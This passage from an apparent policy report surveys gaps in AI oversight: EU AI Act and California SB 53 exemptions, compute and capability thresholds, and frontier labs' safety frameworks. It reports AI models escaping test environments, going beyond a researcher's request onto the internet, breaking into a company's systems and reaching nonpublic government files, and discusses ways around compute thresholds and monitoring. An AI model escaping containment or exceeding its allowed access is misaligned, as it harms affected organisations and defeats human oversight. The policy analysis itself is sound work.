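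They also complain more generally that officials want incident reports to find out whether a model is deceptive or unusually dangerous, but under the definition a developer must report only if it can already show that. Officials would not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description and whether it involved internal use. The report is due within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Counted from OpenAI's announcement, the 15 days would have ended in early August, long after newspapers reported the incident.

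The EU also requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not fine those providers until 2 August 2026. American computer-crime law may not apply either, because it punishes people who intentionally break in, and no person seems to have intended this. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have been a crime.

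The day before it identified its models as the attackers, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED reports that in April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped a closed test system at a researcher's request, then went beyond the request by getting onto the wider internet. Anthropic also reported that systems under evaluation had reached outside organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three organisations were affected and that the evaluations dated back to April, so up to three months passed before the public knew. In September the Australian government confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got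 into nonpublic files on a Medicare statistics portal.

As of late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such failures, according to KQED. The silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others is weak evidence that their models had behaved better, because no law in force required them to disclose failures publicly. The public heard about the July attack as early as it did because the victim was a technology company that could detect it, whereas a small hospital or a town council might never have noticed.

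Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and would give authorities investigative powers and regular information about nonpublic models. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 a year after it passed, also wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A broad reporting duty could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports, and could tempt companies to test less so that they find less to report. Arnold and Llerena answer that companies could send most reports periodically, in anonymous and aggregated form, and that minimum testing requirements would remove the incentive to test less. Periodic, anonymous reporting seems right for near misses, but it would be of little use to a company that needs to know who has just attacked it.

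### Open-weight models

One of the AI Act's two exemptions for open-source AI, Article 2(12), covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences. It does not apply if the system has a high-risk use, falls under the Act's bans, or has to tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's note for developers, calls the exception "surprisingly limited" for this reason.

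Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act exempts developers of some open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for authorities and an information pack for firms that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, the Act favours open source because of its value for research, innovation and economic growth. Openness also partly substitutes for documentation, since anyone can examine the model directly.

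SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it, so a developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model must provide the same transparency report as one that sells access.

The larger gap with open-weight models is practical, because an authority can fine the original developer but usually doesn't know who is running the copies or how they have changed them. How much this matters depends on how capable the copies are. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using a different method, it put the average lag at about three months. Both figures are averages over general ability, so the lag in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

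A rule that binds only the leading companies therefore gains time, probably months and perhaps a year. If a leading model is good at finding security flaws in software, its developer can keep the model closed while software makers fix them. Testing leading models also gives authorities early warning of what anyone will soon be able to download. But unless the rule also covers the companies that follow, a model with similar abilities will later appear without the same safeguards. California's legislators acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

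### Older systems and products with their own regulators

Under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This gap is temporary, and most of those models will be obsolete by the time it closes.

The rule for older high-risk systems is more generous. Under Article 111(2), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system that is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed those rules, which now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. Companies therefore have 16 more months to sell systems that may never have to comply. A vendor could keep a hiring program outside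 most of the Act indefinitely by leaving its design alone. Few vendors can do that for long, because software needs updating, but the rule gives them a reason to describe each update as minor. The Act's bans apply to old systems too, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

Another exemption covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 2(2) of the AI Act leaves cars, aircraft, trains and ships largely to those laws, and the Omnibus added machinery to this group. The aim is to avoid applying two sets of rules to one machine. A robot arm in a factory is therefore outside most of the AI Act but still subject to public oversight, because machinery inspectors can take it off the market. The Commission must also add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these requirements are due to apply by August 2028. It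 is unclear whether inspectors trained to check blades and guards can judge a system that learns.

### Models below the triggers and countries without a law

Many AI systems do not trigger any oversight requirements. In Europe, a narrow model for designing proteins is neither a general-purpose model nor, usually, a high-risk use, so its developer has almost no obligations under the EU AI Act. California invites developers to report incidents with models below its computing threshold but does not require them to. This lack of oversight is appropriate for a spam filter but harder to defend for a small specialised model that could help someone make a pathogen. Its developer may have used a tiny fraction of the computing power specified in the thresholds. The European Commission can designate smaller models as systemic risks, but not specialised ones.

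Many countries have no binding AI law. Those with AI policies differ widely. Biometric Update describes a comparison by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, in which arrangements range from a voluntary federal process in the United States to binding duties in the EU and California. Courts everywhere can still apply older laws on fraud, negligence or privacy, but those laws usually take effect only after harm has occurred, and they give no authority the right to examine a model beforehand.

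### Military and intelligence systems

The broadest exemption in the AI Act is Article 2(3). It excludes AI systems that any type of entity, including a private contractor, sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Recital 24*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's preamble, justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is a better framework for warfare.

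Article 2(3) exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so if an army's image-recognition system later goes to the police, the Act applies to the police use. The boundary between national security, which is outside the Act, and public security, which includes ordinary policing, is hard to draw, as Verfassungsblog notes. The EU's Court of Justice has held in cases on phone data that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, and it might one day read Article 2(3) in the same way. Unless it does, an interior ministry has a good reason to classify as many of its systems as it can under national security.

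The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written the first international treaty on AI, and Article 3 limits the treaty's scope in a similar way. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) lets a state exempt activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The draft excludes national defence without that condition. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The European Commission (2025) describes the same exclusions in the adopted version.

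Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the treaty's security provision as a blanket exemption for every type of entity. The treaty's research exclusion is better drafted than the AI Act's because it depends on whether a test could harm people's rights. The treaty could therefore cover an evaluation that might spill over into another company's computers, even if the model is unreleased. This makes little difference for now, because the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force. It has 21 signatories, including all the G7 countries, but only the EU has ratified it, according to the Council of Europe.

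The United States mostly leaves military AI to the executive's own rules. A Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons and requires that the weapons allow commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. In 2024, President Biden added a list of AI uses forbidden to national-security agencies. Officials can rewrite these rules without a vote in Congress. California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer doesn't have to assess what might happen if the armed forces use its model lawfully. A state would have trouble regulating the federal government in any case.

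### How authorities oversee secret work

Democracies have overseen spies and soldiers for decades, so secrecy does not rule out oversight. In the United States, a committee in each house of Congress reviews intelligence programmes, and the president must by law keep both informed. Inspectors general inside departments have a right to see documents, and they report to both the department's head and Congress. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, has auditors with security clearances who can examine classified weapons projects. In Britain, independent judges approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and in the Netherlands an oversight committee has direct access to the intelligence services' computer systems. All of these overseers could in principle examine a secret AI system without publishing anything about it.

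The public learns very little from this kind of oversight. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate's intelligence committee, asked the director of national intelligence in open session whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was wrong but could not legally say so. Voters found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leak.

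The overseers also depend on the people they oversee. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

Overseeing AI also requires technical skill. A committee that hears about a targeting system can ask whether its use is lawful, but it needs its own engineers to find out how often the system mistakes an ambulance for a truck, and few legislatures have any. These committees also follow the agencies' budgets and programmes, so they may never look at the company that trained the model. In Europe, the civil-liberties group Statewatch finds that the development of security AI remains largely hidden from public view and outside political debate.

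### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over limits on military AI that legislators had not set. Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract for classified work with the Pentagon, refused to let its products power domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Semafor. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, barred the Pentagon's contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

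Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply-chain risk. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while it reviewed the case, though it thought the company would likely suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

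On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. A week later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, announced that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

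Despite its insults, the Pentagon had a respectable argument. Voters elect a president and Congress, not an AI company's board, to decide how the country defends itself. Anyone who objects to unchecked private power, as Vallor and Pettit do, should be uneasy when a supplier decides what an army may do. Anthropic set its limits itself and could drop them next year, and the Pentagon remained free to find a contractor without them.

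But the executive department on the other side of the dispute wanted to decide for itself, which also falls short of public oversight. A rule that permits any lawful use forbids only what the law already forbids, and Congress has written very little law on AI surveillance or autonomous weapons. Lin ruled that the government may not punish a company for criticising it, but she did not decide whether the government may use AI for the purposes that Anthropic had refused. The ruling does show that a court can check a claim of national security when someone with standing and money brings a case, though people under secret surveillance rarely know enough to bring one.

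### The exemptions side by side

| Gap | Legal basis | Reason given | Remaining check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing before release | AI Act, Articles 2(6) and 2(8) | Freedom of research; product rules start at the market | Real-world tests stay covered; lifecycle duties for systemic-risk models |
| Internal use | Unsettled in the AI Act; SB 53 duties apply only to large frontier developers | Sparing smaller companies | Confidential summaries to California; incident reports, mostly after serious harm |
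| Open-source systems and open-weight models | AI Act, Articles 2(12) and 53(2) | Research, innovation and growth | Bans, high-risk and transparency rules; full duties for systemic-risk models |
| Older systems and models | AI Act, Articles 111(2) and 111(3) | Time to adapt | Bans; deadlines in 2027 for models and 2030 for public-sector systems; significant design changes |
| AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft | AI Act, Article 2(2) | Avoiding duplicate rules | Product-safety regulators |
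| Models below every trigger | Definitions in the AI Act and SB 53 | Keeping burdens in line with risk | EU designation of smaller general-purpose models; general law |
| Countries with no AI law | None | Varies, often innovation | Older laws on fraud, negligence and privacy |
| Military and security AI in the EU | AI Act, Article 2(3) | National powers; international law fits better | National oversight bodies; the Act applies to any civilian use |
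| Security and defence under the treaty | Council of Europe convention, Articles 3(2) and 3(4) | National security interests; defence is outside the organisation's remit | International law, including human rights law |
| US federal use of AI | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk; no general federal statute | Federal control of defence and intelligence | Congressional committees, inspectors general, cleared auditors and courts |

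## How does oversight triggered by computing power work?

Lawmakers who want to single out the most powerful AI models have mostly used the amount of compute needed to train them. A developer can estimate this amount before training starts. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. Models trained with more compute have also usually been more capable, though there are important exceptions.

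### From a model's size to a legal number

During training, a language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and a program adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token better. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustment. That gives a simple estimate:

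C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but well under half of the 10^26 that California, New York and Illinois use.

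A developer can also estimate training compute by counting chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 53,000 A100s would reach 10^25 operations in a week. In practice they would take longer, because no real training run uses its chips perfectly. Training at this scale is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 3.4 × 10^25 operations to train, and comments from Anthropic, its developer, suggest that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

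Outsiders have more trouble working out how much compute was used to train a model. When a developer publishes neither N nor D, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's scores on standard tests, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, although the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it. An authority that wants to apply a threshold fairly therefore needs the developer's own records.

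### The thresholds and who reports the figure

In the EU, Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for a systemic-risk model, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training ends. The provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that the provider has not reported.

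In California and Illinois, each developer determines for itself whether it has crossed 10^26 operations. Its transparency reports then cover details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, according to a law firm's summary of the Illinois act on Mondaq, but need not include the compute figure.

| Law | Threshold | Duties above it | Who determines the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
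| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | Notification; model evaluation, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave; risk reduction; incident reports; cybersecurity | The provider, which must notify the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; a risk framework if the developer also meets a revenue test | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's | The developer |
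| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | The developer |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP in the government's 2025 draft decree | Risk assessment and reduction; a system for handling safety incidents | The developer |

No outside party routinely checks these figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical way, in the EU or under the former American rules, to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest, because it also required reports on computing clusters that had very fast internal connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size could in theory perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Donald Trump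 revoked the order in January 2025.

People disagree about how much the lack of checks matters. Transformer's autumn 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls it hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions on a model and then brazenly lying to the government about it. That is plausible for a flagship product with thousands of staff and a cloud contract behind it, but less reassuring for a training run slightly above a threshold, where a developer can choose a favourable way of counting compute without telling an outright lie.

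### How many models are over the line

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it believed were below that level but might be above it. Nobody has a complete current count, partly because many developers do not publish their compute figures. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, so the total should be higher by 2030.

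Far fewer models exceed 10^26 FLOP. The first that Epoch AI knows of was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025 and trained with about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is very uncertain and could be 61 if investment stalls, or 528 if investment surges and more companies compete. In July 2026, the law firm's note on Mondaq still described the number as only a "handful".

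These projections leave out models that developers never reveal. They also count a base model and its later versions as one. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, are a single entry because DeepSeek built R1 on V3. A law that treated every version separately would cover many more models.

The EU did not plan for numbers like these. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter in its code of practice said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 *providers* would have systemic-risk duties. Epoch AI's 33 models came from twelve developers, so the assumption was still roughly right in mid-2025. It becomes doubtful once companies far from the frontier can afford to train at 10^25 FLOP.

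### A first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available way to decide which general-purpose models should be examined more closely. Their main evidence is scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall as training compute rises. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails when many people rely on it. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model.

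They propose that crossing the compute threshold should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results, rather than compute, should determine which safeguards a model needs. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, written largely at the Institute for Law & AI, reach the same conclusion and add that the threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not fully independent. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that, even without a statute, courts could treat compute as one indication of whether a developer should have foreseen a harm.

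The practical argument for using compute is that it limits how many models need testing. If a law instead looked only at dangerous capabilities, someone would have to test every new model for them. Transformer's essay predicts that this would put many start-ups out of business and that most of the testing would be a waste of time. Other filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after a model is released.

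### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on her essay, compares compute with thresholds that work well elsewhere, such as low birth weight. Doctors use birth weight because its link to later harm is direct and well established. Compute is linked to risk through capability, and the links from compute to capability and from capability to risk are both weaker.

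The paper points out that better data, better model designs and improvements after the main training run can all make a model more capable with little extra compute. One of its examples is Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, which performs worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion released only about seven months later. This 22-fold difference in parameters overstates the difference in compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. Falcon's makers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion, which gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama therefore performed better with about a fifth of the compute.

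Cohere argues that harm depends on the training data, the safety work and the setting where people use a model, as well as on compute. It warns that companies may manage their compute figures instead of their risks, and that regulators may neglect present harms while they watch for future ones. Cohere sells AI models, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its claim that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds was wrong for the EU's threshold, which Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 had already crossed in 2023.

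Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy but argue that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. The developer of a large but harmless model has to do some paperwork and testing, after which the authority can relax its oversight. Transformer's essay also accepts that compute is a poor guide to racial bias or fake sexual images, and would leave those harms to other rules.

Using a compute threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach further review. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the contestable argument that ESM3 is general-purpose, so the Commission could designate it anyway. Biden's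 order avoided the problem with a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but no American state has copied it.

### How a fixed threshold wears away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If a capability needs *r* times less compute each year, then after *t* years it needs

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

The time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is therefore log 10 / log *r*. With *r* = 3, which is close to several estimates for language models, that is about 2.1 years. With *r* = 6 it is about 1.3 years. Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP:

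| Years later | Compute needed if r = 3 | Compute needed if r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At either rate, a developer could build a model with that skill by the third year while staying below the EU's threshold. It could stay below the American states' threshold almost from the start. The table assumes steady progress, but real progress is uneven and may differ between skills, so the table is better as a guide to the size of the problem than as a forecast.

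Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. A threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a sixteenth of the size of the largest run two years later. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are ordinary for their time. It also misses new models that have the capabilities that alarmed lawmakers when they set it.

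### Reused models and longer thinking

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to get a frontier-level model while keeping its counted compute below frontier level. A developer can fine-tune a smaller trained model (train it further on selected material), build parts of existing models into a new one, expand a small trained model into a bigger one, or let a model do much more computation each time it answers.

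Laws differ on whether to count compute used outside the main training run. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, while Biden's order did not specify. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. Heim and Koessler would exclude all of this, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total and it would be impractical for a regulator to remeasure a model every time a customer adjusts it. But they also report that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, so a regulator that excludes them could miss large gains in capability. Their advice also predates the heavy use of compute for reinforcement learning that began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before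 they answer, and the 1% figure is now too low for many leading models.

Inference compute, the computation a model performs when it answers, is a bigger gap because the training figure doesn't include it. Generating a token takes about 2 × N operations, so Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer. A hundred such answers take about two billionths of the computation used to train it. If the model solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, which they rarely are completely, the chance of at least one success in a hundred is 99.4%. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily check each one, as with breaking into a computer.

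Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU's threshold, Biden's order and Britain's plans for frontier AI do not address inference. He writes that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in one design may need only 10^24 in another that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. He gives no measurement for this hundredfold reduction, so it is better read as an illustration. Epoch AI's list has firmer evidence. Epoch AI places OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 above 10^25 FLOP, since OpenAI probably built them on large base models, but judges that the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are likely below it, even though all three were strong at mathematics and programming for their time.

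Inference costs money on every use, so fewer people can afford a skill that depends on thousands of attempts. It also often runs on a cloud company's computers, where rules could apply. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI during inference, and finds that some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. None of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Watching individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than asking a company how long it ran its chips. The ratings are mostly one author's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

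### Moving the threshold or adding to it

The simplest remedy is for regulators to change the threshold. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without reopening the AI Act. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The French company Mistral has an obvious stake, since Epoch AI estimates that its Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also support revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. By April, however, the Commission had not committed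 to an update.

Setting the threshold is difficult partly because it serves two purposes that call for opposite changes. To spot new dangers when they first appear, it should rise with the largest training runs, but to keep known dangers under supervision, it should fall as those dangers become cheaper to reproduce. Heim and Koessler see reasons for both, and add that society may also get better at defending itself, which would justify a higher threshold. If the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would have been above it, out of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate.

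A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would rise automatically as runs grew. Under Epoch AI's middle scenario, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would exceed that threshold, few enough for a small office to examine properly. This approach also fits the AI Act's concept of systemic risk, which compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time. But a model could drop out of the tier when a competitor trained a bigger one, even though it had not become any safer. Developers also could not be sure of their models' status if the largest run was secret.

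Trump's voluntary scheme for frontier models lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, instead of setting a numerical threshold. An official can respond to unexpected developments faster than legislators can change a statute, but companies cannot tell in advance whether their models will be covered.

The remaining option is to combine compute with tests of what a model can do. Some versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models above a compute threshold and also models with similar capabilities. Transformer's essay concedes that the second clause is "a bit of a fudge", since a developer below the threshold has to test its model to find out whether the law requires tests. A cheap screening test would make this less circular. Regulators could require it above a fairly low compute threshold, where the only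 other duty would be to notify them, and reserve full evaluations for models that score well on it or use nearly as much compute as the largest training runs. Small companies would have a little more to do than they have now, but a reasoning model like o4-mini would no longer escape scrutiny just because it took little compute to train.

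## How can oversight rise with what a system is able to do?

A developer can count computing power before anybody knows what a model will do. A capability threshold applies later and more directly: heavier safeguards or duties begin once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. AI companies developed the method for their own use, and lawmakers have borrowed parts of it. With hacking as the example, it goes like this:

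1. Name a dangerous ability. Here it is finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks.
2. Set the level that matters. Many models can find a bug in a badly written program, so the line has to be higher, perhaps at attacking well-protected systems without a person's help.
3. Test for it, with standard sets of problems and with experts who try to get the most out of the model.
4. Decide whether the model has reached the level. Test scores seldom settle this, so somebody has to judge.
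5. Apply the safeguards for that level. Some stop thieves from copying the weights, and others stop users, or the model itself, from putting the ability to harmful use.
6. Test again, both to see whether the safeguards hold and because the model may change.

In *Risk Tiers*, a memo on an expert meeting at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) want developers to classify a system repeatedly, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release. A released model can move up a risk tier when someone gives it better tools. It can also move up when the model itself hasn't changed, if a skilled terrorist group appears or someone publishes a new way around its safeguards.

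### The companies' tiers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, but they differ on which abilities to name and how many levels to set.

| Framework | Abilities with thresholds | Levels | What reaching a level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
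| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (as rewritten in February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons; separate thresholds for the rest | Protection against misuse and theft; published reports on risk |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; evading human control | "Critical capability levels", one or two for each ability | Tighter security for the weights; a written safety argument before release |

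The abilities a framework leaves out matter as much as the levels it sets. After Anthropic rewrote its framework in February, it had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, the ability for which OpenAI has now used its top level. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025, while Google DeepMind added manipulation. The EU's code of practice covers harmful manipulation, so a developer that signs it must assess that risk even if its own framework omits it.

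OpenAI's levels have also changed meaning. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, had four levels, and the second, from 2025, dropped Low and Medium. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* counts this as a loss because those levels helped readers see how far a model had progressed. The rules for the top levels changed more. Under the first version, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High with its safeguards in place, or continue developing one that still scored Critical. Under the second, it may release even a Critical model if it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the new structure more sensible but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that they work, which leaves little commitment. This objection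 began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal.

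On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was at this level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. Without waiting for certainty, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and put automatic monitors on every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

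OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) illustrates how much oversight can delay development and how much computation it can require. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the monitored models. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in as well as to the evidence about Astra, so the threshold was only part of the reason.

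OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the final decision on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

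That is strong evidence of ability, but it did not by itself settle whether the threshold was met. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert trials OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two are not many. OpenAI read its own rule cautiously, but another company, or OpenAI under more financial pressure, might not.

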